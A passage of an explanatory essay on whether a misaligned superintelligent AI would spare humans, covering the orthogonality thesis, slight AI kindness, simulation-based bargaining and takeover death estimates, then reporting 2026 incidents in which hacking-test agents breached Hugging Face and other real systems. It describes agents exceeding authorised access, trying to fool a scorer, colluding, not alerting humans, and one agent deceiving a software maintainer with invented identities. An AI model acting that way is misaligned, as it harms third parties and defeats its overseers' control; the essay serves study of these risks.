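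Waser's idea is more plausible for societies than for single agents. A society whose members constantly cheat one another may collapse or lose out to societies with better norms. But a single AI that nobody could defeat would face no such competition. Cooperation within groups also tends to need enforcement. *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009), a set of slides from Omohundro's company Self-Aware Systems, cites the immune system, which protects the body against cancer, and the police and courts, which protect society against criminals.

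Waser does not rely on intelligence alone to make a machine ethical. A critical design decision in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* is whether to require moral emotions that the machine can't alter any more than people can alter theirs. A machine with such emotions might well be safe, but only because its designers had given it the right ones.

### Does an agent need a wish to dominate?

Pinker argues that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He thinks human despots' desire to rule is a product of natural selection, so a machine could be very good at solving problems without having it. Pagel similarly attributes ambition to our history as organisms that had to survive and reproduce. He expects machines to be selfless and easy to teach to cooperate, like driverless cars that travel nose to tail at high speed.

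A machine need not share human ambitions, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares's argument doesn't assume that it does. The agent in their Bit Universe burns the human region because it needs the energy elsewhere. A paperclip maximiser could even be selfless, in that it would destroy itself if that produced more paperclips.

Pagel makes an exception for machines that can change their own behaviour and have to compete for resources such as electricity to survive. He thinks these could become self-interested and capable of "unspeakable" acts, but only if people started the process. People might do so unintentionally by giving a machine a large enough task, because it would need electricity that others also want and couldn't finish the task if it lost its supply.

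Pinker also asks why an AI would want to disable its safeguards. It might do so because they sometimes kept it from achieving its goal, just as the off switch can keep the robot from fetching coffee. An AI that valued the safeguards for their own sake would have a reason to keep them, but its designers would first have to make it value them.

Pinker describes intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself." If he is right, greater intelligence would not by itself make an agent want to dominate people or be kind to them.

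### The orthogonality thesis

Pinker's view of intelligence is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Armstrong defends a narrower version because he thinks the thesis is false taken literally. For example, an agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay highly intelligent for long, and an agent can't function if describing its goal takes five planets' worth of material. He excludes goals that are impossibly complex or refer to the agent's own intelligence, and claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any other goal.

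One of Armstrong's arguments involves an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose engineers connect an oracle to an AI of human ability whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. For each decision, the AI asks the oracle what would happen if it took each option, then chooses the one that leads to the most paperclips. Together, the two systems behave like a superintelligence with that goal. Someone who thinks such a superintelligence is impossible has to explain why nobody could build the oracle or use it this way. In response to the objection that any mind clever enough to be an oracle would refuse to help, Armstrong points out that every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions, and he finds it implausible that this skill would work only for agents with certain goals.

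He contrasts his view with the "convergence" thesis, that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. This thesis may sound plausible when phrased in terms of "rational beings" and "morality", but much less so in terms of "superefficient algorithms" and "tasks". He quotes an online commenter who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The thesis also implies that designers who expected an AI's goals to drift towards morality and tried to prevent it would always fail.

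For AIs that people could build, Armstrong defends only the weaker claim that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on their goals, and he doesn't claim to have proved it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people switch between a modest and a stronger reading of Bostrom's thesis. They defend the claim that a highly intelligent agent with bad goals is theoretically possible, then write as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. The objection is fair. Armstrong himself expects the first advanced AIs to come from particular teams aiming for a narrow range of goals. He says that for those teams, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone won't supply good goals.

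### Would an agent discover moral truths and obey them?

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, to the extent that people can work out ethics by reasoning. But it might not act on its conclusions. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström identifies three assumptions that would together ensure that it did:

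- **Moral realism.** Objective moral truths exist.
- **Moral cognitivism.** Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
- **Moral internalism.** Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them must act on them.

Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. In a 2020 survey cited by Dung, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or accept that other motives can outweigh moral ones.

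Dung argues that even strong internalism, on which a sincere moral judgement always motivates, wouldn't make a superintelligence safe. He considers amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well but don't care about it. One might be a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice but feels no urge to follow it. Strong internalists can accept that such a professor could exist, but they say the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements, because the words lack their usual connection to motivation. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, strong internalists would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

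Dung also discusses a more cautious argument from the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, it might be hard to build a very capable AI without also giving it moral abilities. Dung replies that an AI could have those abilities without wanting to use them for moral ends. A con artist, for instance, may be very sensitive to other people's hopes and fears but use this to rob them. Railton's hypothesis could still be true of some ways of training AI, and Dung's reply shows only that moral ability does not guarantee moral behaviour.

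People might not survive even if a superintelligence discovered moral truths and obeyed them. Häggström recounts a hypothetical case from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in which morality requires maximising pleasure. An AI that obeyed this morality would turn all the matter it could into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would convert them too. Bostrom suggests that if people could choose the AI's values, they might give up almost the whole accessible universe to maximising pleasure but keep the Milky Way for themselves.

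Häggström thinks the Tall Order should lower our estimate of the danger, because nobody can rule it out, but not to zero. For example, someone who gives the Tall Order a 30% chance and would otherwise put the risk at 10% should lower that estimate to no less than 7%.

*The domain of orthogonality* explains that Bostrom tries to make his thesis independent of this dispute. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Even if moral facts motivated every fully rational agent, an agent might have this skill without being fully rational.

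### Does the argument use two notions of intelligence?

That definition is the target of Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reconstruct the usual argument for danger as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

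They think the first premise is true of general intelligence, the broad kind people have, which includes the ability to question one's own goals. They think the second is true only of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one already has. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon reject the objection that instrumental intelligence is dangerous enough by itself. Existing game-playing programs have plenty of it, they argue, but have no information about anything beyond the board. To threaten anyone, such a program would have to reason about the world outside the game. They consider it arbitrary to suppose that a much-improved Go program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go."

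Häggström replies that the program could consider both thoughts, just as it could consider whether the Moon is made of green cheese, but would accept only what it found to be true. If "more important" meant "leading to more wins", the second thought would be false. If it meant "preventing more suffering", the program might agree and carry on regardless, since it cares only about winning. So the line isn't arbitrary, because thinking about the off switch helps the program win and caring about suffering doesn't.

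Häggström also relies on Omohundro's point that an agent judges any change of goal by its present goal. A paperclip maximiser would therefore nearly always refuse to change its goal to preserving ecosystems. Häggström allows for exceptions. For example, a stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser changes its goal, and offer to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does.

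The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't recognise that ecosystems mattered more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that abandoned paperclips for this reason would never have had them as its final goal. He later conceded that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a stable goal of that kind, which the Tall Order would rule out.

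Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people reflect on their goals and change them. Dung suggests that AI systems may differ from people because training sets their goals separately from their ability to reason. Reinforcement learning can make a system very good at earning almost any reward, including a meaningless one. One game-playing system learned to move in circles forever because doing so earned points. But Turner and Tadepalli caution that a trained system doesn't necessarily pursue the reward used to train it. An advanced AI could end up with several conflicting goals and revise them much as people do.

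Such revision wouldn't necessarily make the AI more ethical. Armstrong asks why, if an AI's goals would change, we should expect them to converge instead of scattering more widely. In comments on Häggström's paper, he also raised the intermediate possibility that reflection could lead to any of a limited number of goals, depending on the goals the AI started with. Designers would then need to identify which of these final goals are good and give the AI starting goals close enough to one of them.

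Müller and Cannon also accept that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. Their objection therefore doesn't affect the claim about incentives, which assumes that the agent is powerful and requires only that it be good at finding means to its ends. They dispute that an agent could become powerful enough to escape human control without also becoming able to question its goals. But even an agent that could question its goals would need some reason to replace them with better ones.

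## Would slight concern, or caution about observers, protect humans?

If an AI had to give up almost nothing to spare people, a faint wish for them to live might be enough to make it do so, even if it never became ethical. A faint suspicion that somebody was watching and would reward it might also be enough.

### Why an AI might care a little

In another exchange with Soares, Christiano uses "kindness" narrowly, to mean the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping existing weak agents get what they want. People kill cows, but they care slightly about what cows want, and Christiano thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on weaker creatures' preferences. He takes Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. Humans are his only example of a smart mind, so he finds it strange to be that confident that AIs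 will be a million times less kind.

Christiano expects an AI's goals to be a jumble of separate wants, so kindness has many chances to be one of them. Training would do little to remove a want that took only a trillionth of the AI's resources to satisfy. AI systems also learn by imitating people, who are often kind, and their trainers reward them for treating people well.

Yudkowsky replies that human kindness came from a series of accidents that an AI wouldn't share. For example, our ancestors needed to trade favours, weren't clever enough to track exactly who was kin, and understood others by empathy. Christiano answers that if ten different accidents each made humans a little kinder, kindness has many possible causes, and other minds probably have some of their own. He concedes that evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly stupid, whereas engineers keep training an AI as it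 becomes smarter. He says an AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap would eventually stop being kind.

Christiano's figure for humans is a guess, and humans are a single example, which is weak evidence of how common kindness is among possible minds. But this evidence is still a good reason not to be nearly certain that AIs will have no kindness.

### How much concern would be enough?

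In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would lose more from this delay than from the sunlight or matter that people use, because distant galaxies keep moving out of reach.

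*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay loses three galaxies, or about one five-billionth of the reachable universe. A month's delay would therefore lose a quarter of a galaxy, which is a tiny share of the total but contains about 25 billion stars if the galaxy is like ours.

Whether slight concern is enough depends on how the AI values those stars. Suppose its utility is the number of galaxies it gets plus a bonus, w, if people survive. It will accept a month's delay only if w is at least 0.25, so it has to value humanity's survival as much as 25 billion stars. A concern worth a billion stars would be too weak, as small concerns were under Theorem 3. But if the AI's utility is the logarithm of the number of galaxies plus w, the delay lowers its utility by only about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹.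 Doubling its galaxies would raise it by 0.69, so a concern worth about a forty-billionth of that would be enough.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objects that valuing something slightly doesn't mean devoting any resources to it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents doesn't spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples, but buys only peaches unless they also like variety. Greenblatt answers that by slight caring he means being willing to give up somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources. He thinks this kind of caring is natural, because even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. He accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour humans. So the disagreement is about what goals training produces, and knowing that sparing people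 would take few resources doesn't settle it. The result in Mohseni's model also depends on the AI's goal, because the concern required to protect humans keeps rising with the AI's capability only if that goal is insatiable.

Greenblatt lists three other ways slight concern could fail to protect humans. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay would lose it far more than a millionth of what it wanted. Several AIs might be racing one another, and any that paused to protect people would lose much of its share. Or the AI might never get round to protecting people, just as human organisations rarely do things that take very few resources but are very low priorities.

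### What the AI might care about instead

Soares doubts that an AI's slight concern for people would take a form that benefited them. An AI might spend a trillionth of its resources on granting people's wishes, for instance, and only the most careful people would make wishes that left them alive and well. It would also have to decide how to satisfy a baby's preferences, including whether to let the baby grow up.

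He doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He suspects that if we met a young alien species, we would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it wanted. An agent can also care about something and still devote no resources to it, if it could use them for something similar that it cares about more. An AI that liked humans might therefore replace us with beings it liked better.

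Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, expects ideas like "kindness" to change unpredictably as a mind becomes more powerful and thinks them through. An AI might come to see no reason to favour the people who happen to be alive over all the minds it could create. It might prefer an idealised "human" that we wouldn't recognise as human.

Christiano replies that ordinary people who wanted to help a weaker species would ask it what it wanted, find that it didn't want to die, and not kill it. They wouldn't need a complete theory of its interests. He also points out that Habryka's argument would apply to humans who reflected for a long time, and he doesn't believe they would give up nearly all their kindness to existing creatures.

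Christiano's reply is convincing if the AI cares about what living people say they want, but not if it cares about something else it learned from human data. The reader who compared peaches with apples suggests that an AI might have small motives to make Earth as law-abiding as possible or to cure cancer, and that acting on these could kill everyone. During the exchange, Soares came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI with arbitrary goals would keep people and warp them to suit its tastes instead of killing them.

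Even an AI that wanted people to live might choose a cheap way to keep them alive. Greenblatt considers three:

- **Preserving the Earth.** This is the most expensive, though it would still probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources.
- **Keeping people in a shelter.** The AI could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere around them.
- **Uploading them.** The AI would scan people's brains and run them as software, which might take only a trillionth of its resources.

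### How many people would die in a takeover?

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths at around 50%. Greenblatt lowered his own estimates there to about a 40% chance that a takeover would kill more than half of all people and a 20% chance that it would kill more than 99%.

His 2025 estimates are more detailed. He defines "takeover" as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, excluding cases where they gain it through deals with people and largely honour those deals. He counts someone as dead if an AI rewires their brain without their consent and makes them a very different person, but not if they agree to have their mind uploaded.

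| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average, including through extinction |
| A wish to kill or remake people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including through extinction |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| All causes together | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average, including through extinction |

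The overall figure combines a 25% chance that everyone dies with a 75% chance that about 35% of people die. An AI's slight concern for humans mainly reduces deaths from industrial expansion. It does much less to prevent deaths during the takeover, because an AI that might lose could gain a great deal by killing its opponents. Matolcsi agrees that an AI with a reason to spare people might still bomb a country if that brought it closer to victory.

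Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and an 80% chance that such a motive would be enough, which together make about 70%. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and his total depends heavily on the first estimate. One reader of the notes accepts the structure of the argument but puts the first chance no higher than 10–15%. This reader thinks that getting an AI to care about people in the right way would take very successful alignment work, which would probably have prevented the takeover. At 12%, slight concern would protect people from industrial expansion in only about 10% of takeovers. Nobody has data that could show which estimate is closer to the truth.

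### Could the AI be taking a test?

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if it suspected that it was in a computer simulation whose makers were watching it. Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. It also appears in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture".

In 2022 Soares argued against several versions of this idea. He doesn't think people could fool a superintelligence with present-day technology, since the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation they could run. He also argued that people couldn't compensate an AI for its restraint with resources it had given them. If it handed over half the universe and got back 1%, it would have 51%, when it could have kept everything by refusing.

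Matolcsi's proposal avoids both problems because the reward comes from civilisations that succeeded in building a safe superintelligence. They would simulate many worlds in which an AI is about to take over. If the AI took power but committed to never harming the people on Earth, they would reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harmed people, or tried to find out whether the world was real before making the commitment, they would stop it. An AI in the real world couldn't tell that it wasn't in one of these simulations, so it would also have reason to make the commitment before investigating and not to harm people.

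Suppose an AI wants only paperclips, and leaving people the Earth costs it one planet. If p is its probability of being in such a simulation, sparing people is worthwhile when:

10 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

This holds if p is above 1/11, or about 9%. The AI could raise p by supposing that there are many simulations for each real world, but the successful civilisations would have to pay the AI in every one of them. What matters to an AI that values all planets equally is the total payment. If a fraction q of civilisations succeed and the rest fail, those that succeed have to pay more than (1 − q)/q planets for each planet that an AI gives up:

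| Fraction of civilisations that succeed | Planets each must pay per planet spared |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 1 |
| 10% | More than 9 |
| 1% | More than 99 |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | More than 4 × 10²² |

The last row represents Soares's objection that the outcome may already be nearly fixed. If our civilisation's chance of success were the same as that of winning 75 coin tosses in a row, its successful counterparts couldn't secure even one star for us by trade. They would have to offer about 4 × 10²² stars in exchange, and the reachable universe has only about 1.5 × 10²¹. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that the odds are that poor. He also argues that the relevant fraction is the share of all civilisations roughly like ours that succeed, not only those in our exact position.

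An AI that cares about delay would also have to be offered more. A year's delay loses three galaxies, so ten planets would be far too little. Matolcsi thinks the loss could be larger, since alien civilisations might claim space before the AI reaches it. He estimates this loss at no more than one part in a hundred million of reachable resources for each year of delay, and thinks successful civilisations could offer one part in ten million.

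### Who would pay, and why for humans?

The calculation assumes that somebody will pay. Matolcsi says he would put much of his future wealth into the scheme, but readers of his essay point out that he can't bind his future self. One compares his promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comics when he grows up. Matolcsi thinks a grown man might well honour such a vow if it cost him only a hundred-millionth of his wealth. The reader replies that future people might have a good use for every planet, so even a small payment could be a real sacrifice.

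Soares also asks why the makers of a simulation would reward an AI for being kind to humans, rather than for building giant gold obelisks or pursuing its own goals as efficiently as possible. Matolcsi answers that the descendants of humans have an obvious reason to simulate Earth at this moment in its history, so an AI would think of them early. That is plausible, though an AI that had defeated humanity could also have reasons to simulate its own origins. Matolcsi admits that an AI might be unable to guess what its observers wanted, or might refuse to give up a real planet for a hypothetical reward.

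Aliens that the AI might meet later could also pay for human survival. Soares thinks an AI might scan people's brains before killing them, in case a kind alien civilisation wanted to buy the scans and revive the people. Their revival would depend entirely on the aliens' compassion. Greenblatt is more hopeful because only a tiny fraction of powerful civilisations would need to care about human survival. But the AI would have to expect payment and want what the aliens offered.

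An AI might also worry that aliens would refuse to deal with it if it had betrayed its makers. Soares doubts that this worry would protect us, since an AI could betray people who couldn't check its intentions and still keep its word to aliens who could. The aliens might not see the AI's treatment of people as a threat to themselves.

Caution about observers could also make an AI more dangerous, because an AI that would spare people for a possible reward might betray them for a larger one. *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (Redwood Research, 2026) considers AIs that pursue reward and may respond to rewards promised for much later. A hostile country, or a misaligned AI that expected to take over, could promise such an AI a reward for helping to disempower its developers.

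### Would agents that reason alike cooperate?

Some people hope that a very rational AI would cooperate with us even without an observer. Their argument starts from a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program with the same information. The copies will make the same choice, and each does better if both help than if both refuse. On some theories of rational choice, each copy should therefore help. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes, each copy should refuse because its choice has no effect on the other's.

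Soares favours a theory under which copies of an agent help each other, but he denies that following it makes the agent friendly. The copies cooperate because each gets more of what it wants that way. The same agent would refuse to help a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because helping wouldn't change what the rock does.

Soares thinks people would usually be in the rock's position. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that an AI would give them half the universe in return for its release. They release it because they think an expected quarter of the universe is better than they could hope for from the next AI. They would release an honest AI and a treacherous one alike, and the treacherous one would keep the whole universe instead of half. A deal could work only if the engineers could inspect an AI's mind and tell whether it would keep its word. He expects that anyone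 who could do this could do better by building an AI that helped people without a deal.

Real AIs may not reason in the required way. Redwood Research (2026) argued in March that an AI that seeks reward within each training task would probably follow causal decision theory. Training would tend to remove any habit of giving up reward on one task so that similar versions of the AI would do the same on others. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni cautions more generally that agents that cooperate with similar reasoners may do well by some measure of expected utility without acquiring more resources or becoming more common.

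### Survival without control

Most of these arguments, if they succeed, would save people's lives but leave an AI in charge. Under Matolcsi's main proposal, people would live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, while the AI took the rest of the universe and stopped them from building another AI. He would give up ten planets for this outcome, and two for one in which the AI killed most people but left some alive and free. Christiano calls handing power to AI a serious and irreversible decision that would probably be a mistake even if billions of people didn't die.

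An AI would also have to give up far more to return control to humans than to keep them alive. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for people could delay its expansion by several years for their sake. But returning control to them would mean risking everything else it wanted. Slight concern could therefore be enough for an AI to keep people alive, yet billions of times too weak for it to let them decide their own future.

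Matolcsi thinks people could get more from an AI that wanted only to survive or to finish one limited task. He would ask it to build a successor that served humans and protected the original AI, and then hand over power. In the simulations, an AI that did this would be certain to survive. One that spared people but kept power would have a 50% chance of surviving, and one that harmed them unnecessarily would have at most a 25% chance.

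Suppose such an AI thinks there is an 80% chance that it is in a simulation. It also thinks that in the real world it would certainly survive if it kept power and would have a 95% chance of surviving if it handed power over. Its overall chance of survival is then 99% if it hands over power, 60% if it spares people but stays in charge, and at most 40% if it harms them. Handing over power remains the best choice as long as the AI thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is above about 9%. But Matolcsi says the AI could instead conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times and let every copy succeed. He doesn't know whether an AI would prefer that to giving up power.

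## How do present AI agents treat third parties?

No existing AI has a decisive strategic advantage, so nobody can observe how an AI with one would treat people. But companies now let agents built on language models work autonomously for hours or days. In 2026, some of these agents broke into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with their tasks, and one tried to deceive a stranger. Most of the detailed records come from tests of hacking ability, in which a company or institute tells an agent to attack a practice target. Here, a third party is anyone outside that target.

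### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and didn't intend to release. Each agent had to attack a practice program through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. They got around both restrictions through a service that supplied them with software. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, gained administrator-level access to some of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

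For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had set up a shared message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve as instructed, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit didn't give access to the flag. Within hours, the agents found a way to calculate the flag for any task. But their instructions said they would fail if they used any method other than exploiting that flaw, and they inferred from a published description of the test that a scorer would read the record of their actions. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly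 hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Unlike the all-knowing agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, they seriously damaged a third party to get information they didn't need.

Some agents asked for data before they took any without permission. On 10 July, agents requested access to private datasets on Hugging Face, and a few requests succeeded. Other requests got no reply, and the agents had no way to request some of the data. Not all the requests were honest. One agent used a stolen login for its request because the account looked more established. Early the next morning, one agent found a way to extract data without permission, and hundreds of others soon joined in. This sequence resembles what the theory predicts, that an indifferent agent deals with others only while that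 works better than taking from them.

### What the agents were after

The models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives investigators some evidence of their motives. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could have several motives:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
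|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring to see what turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

OpenAI puts more weight on the second row and says the agents were looking for solutions online. Both accounts tie the attack to the tests the agents were taking, and neither describes an agent that wanted to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously.

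The third row is the most relevant to instrumental convergence. Two-thirds of the agents showed interest in equipment and logins that would be useful for many purposes. Agents on the board also gained administrator rights over the software service and took over an outside computer to get better internet access. No one had given them a goal of acquiring resources, but they acquired them because it seemed likely to help with a narrow task, as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect.

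The agents often wrote that the attack went beyond what they had permission to do. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. One agent refused to take part, calling the activity malicious.

Ethical concerns sometimes limited the damage instead. An agent that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines chose not to, though it kept using stolen logins. Another agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after a third objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access.

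If their written reasoning is a fair guide, these agents weren't completely indifferent to third parties. Their concern led them to avoid some harmful steps that the attack didn't need, but it rarely stopped them from pursuing the attack. This matches Theorem 3, where a larger gain outweighs slight concern.

In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators also found no case in which an agent tried to alert humans to the problem, and only three to six in which one considered it. Some agents wrote that reporting the problem wasn't their task, while others saw no obvious way to report it and didn't look for one.

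This evidence has some weaknesses. A transcript can run to millions of words, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. The model made mistakes, tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and was one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in the table carefully. About 7% of the transcripts also contained actions the agents had falsified, although the cases the investigators found were small experiments. The broad course of events is better established than the motives, because Hugging Face and OpenAI have their own records.

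### How the agents treated one another

The agents cooperated with one another far more readily than with Hugging Face. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some passed on their notes as their time ran out. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that took other agents' results without sharing their own. Explicit exchanges of favours were rare.

Some agents even risked failing so that others could learn something. One agent had plenty of time left when others urged it to end its run for an experiment. It agreed because it had already seen the flag by a forbidden route and thought it would fail anyway ("Our own utility maybe already near zero"). Agents with more to lose were sometimes less generous. One removed its own experiment minutes before submitting its answer because it thought the experiment might make it fail.

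Redwood Research had argued in March that training would tend to remove any habit of giving up reward to help similar copies. These agents' behavior suggests that the habit can survive, at least where helping means giving up little reward. OpenAI thinks the habit came from training in which agents did better by working together through an official tool. The agents may not have reasoned their way to cooperation the way Soares's ideal agent would.

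Agents that tried to cooperate also overwrote one another's work, and nobody could tell who had written a message. At least 19 agents adopted digital signatures to prove their identity. This solved part of the problem that Goldstein expects to make agreements between humans and AIs difficult, but only among the agents themselves.

This is some evidence that AI agents can quickly organise against the wishes of the people running them. It is weaker evidence about how rival AIs would behave, because about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model and the rest came from the same company. They had similar tasks and nothing to divide among themselves. Two AIs competing for the same power station might behave very differently.

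### When an agent thinks the world is a simulation

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment.

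Three different models were involved, and each responded differently to signs that its target was real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** broke into a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It did so in four runs and reached several hundred rows of the company's data. In every run, it eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It then used login details from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
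- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one. When it worked out that the system was real and had nothing to do with the test, it stopped.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. Matolcsi hopes that an AI that suspects it is in a simulation will spare people, but Mythos 5 drew the opposite conclusion. It had no reason to expect a reward for restraint, and it thought the people it might harm were part of the exercise.

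Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure to give the models good values. It found no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal, and it argues that the models had some reason to believe their instructions. This is a good explanation for much of what the research model did, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that models that recognised a real system carried on because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but its own description reports this reasoning in only two of the four runs.

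The research model was the newest of the three, and Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better. It acknowledges that three models in three different situations can't establish a trend.

### Deceiving a stranger

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had a similar experience in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into a simulated network. AISI let the agents use the internet so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

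The worst case involved Mythos 5, which tried to add malicious code to a publicly used software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several identities, and used those identities to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI described this in its full report as its clearest example of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

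Unlike the agents in the Hugging Face breach, this one treated a human as an obstacle it could get past by talking to him. Grace expects communication to make trade between AIs and people possible, but this agent used it to deceive him and offered him nothing in return for what it wanted.

AISI can't say for certain when the agent understood that its actions were affecting the real world, and its analysis so far is mixed. But some of the agent's behaviour would be harmful whether or not it understood this, because it tried to get what it wanted by misleading whoever it was dealing with.

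### How often does it happen?

The overwhelming majority of AISI's runs went as intended, and so did nearly all of those that Anthropic reviewed. But the rates differ so much that a single figure for "AI agents" would mean little:

| Test | Runs or tasks | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review: runs with a break-in | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| AISI, Mythos 5: runs with unsanctioned actions | 43 | 9 | 21% |
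| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol: runs with unsanctioned actions | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| AISI, the other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Anthropic's low figure is weak evidence of restraint, because it includes every run in which a model could have reached the internet, even those in which the model never came across a real system. To measure restraint, we would need to know how many models found a real system that would have helped them and left it alone, but those runs wouldn't appear among the incidents.

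AISI's figures are also unreliable. One agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. The five models with no incidents averaged only about nine runs each. A model with a one-in-five chance of misbehaving in each run would still have about a 13% chance of completing nine runs without an incident.

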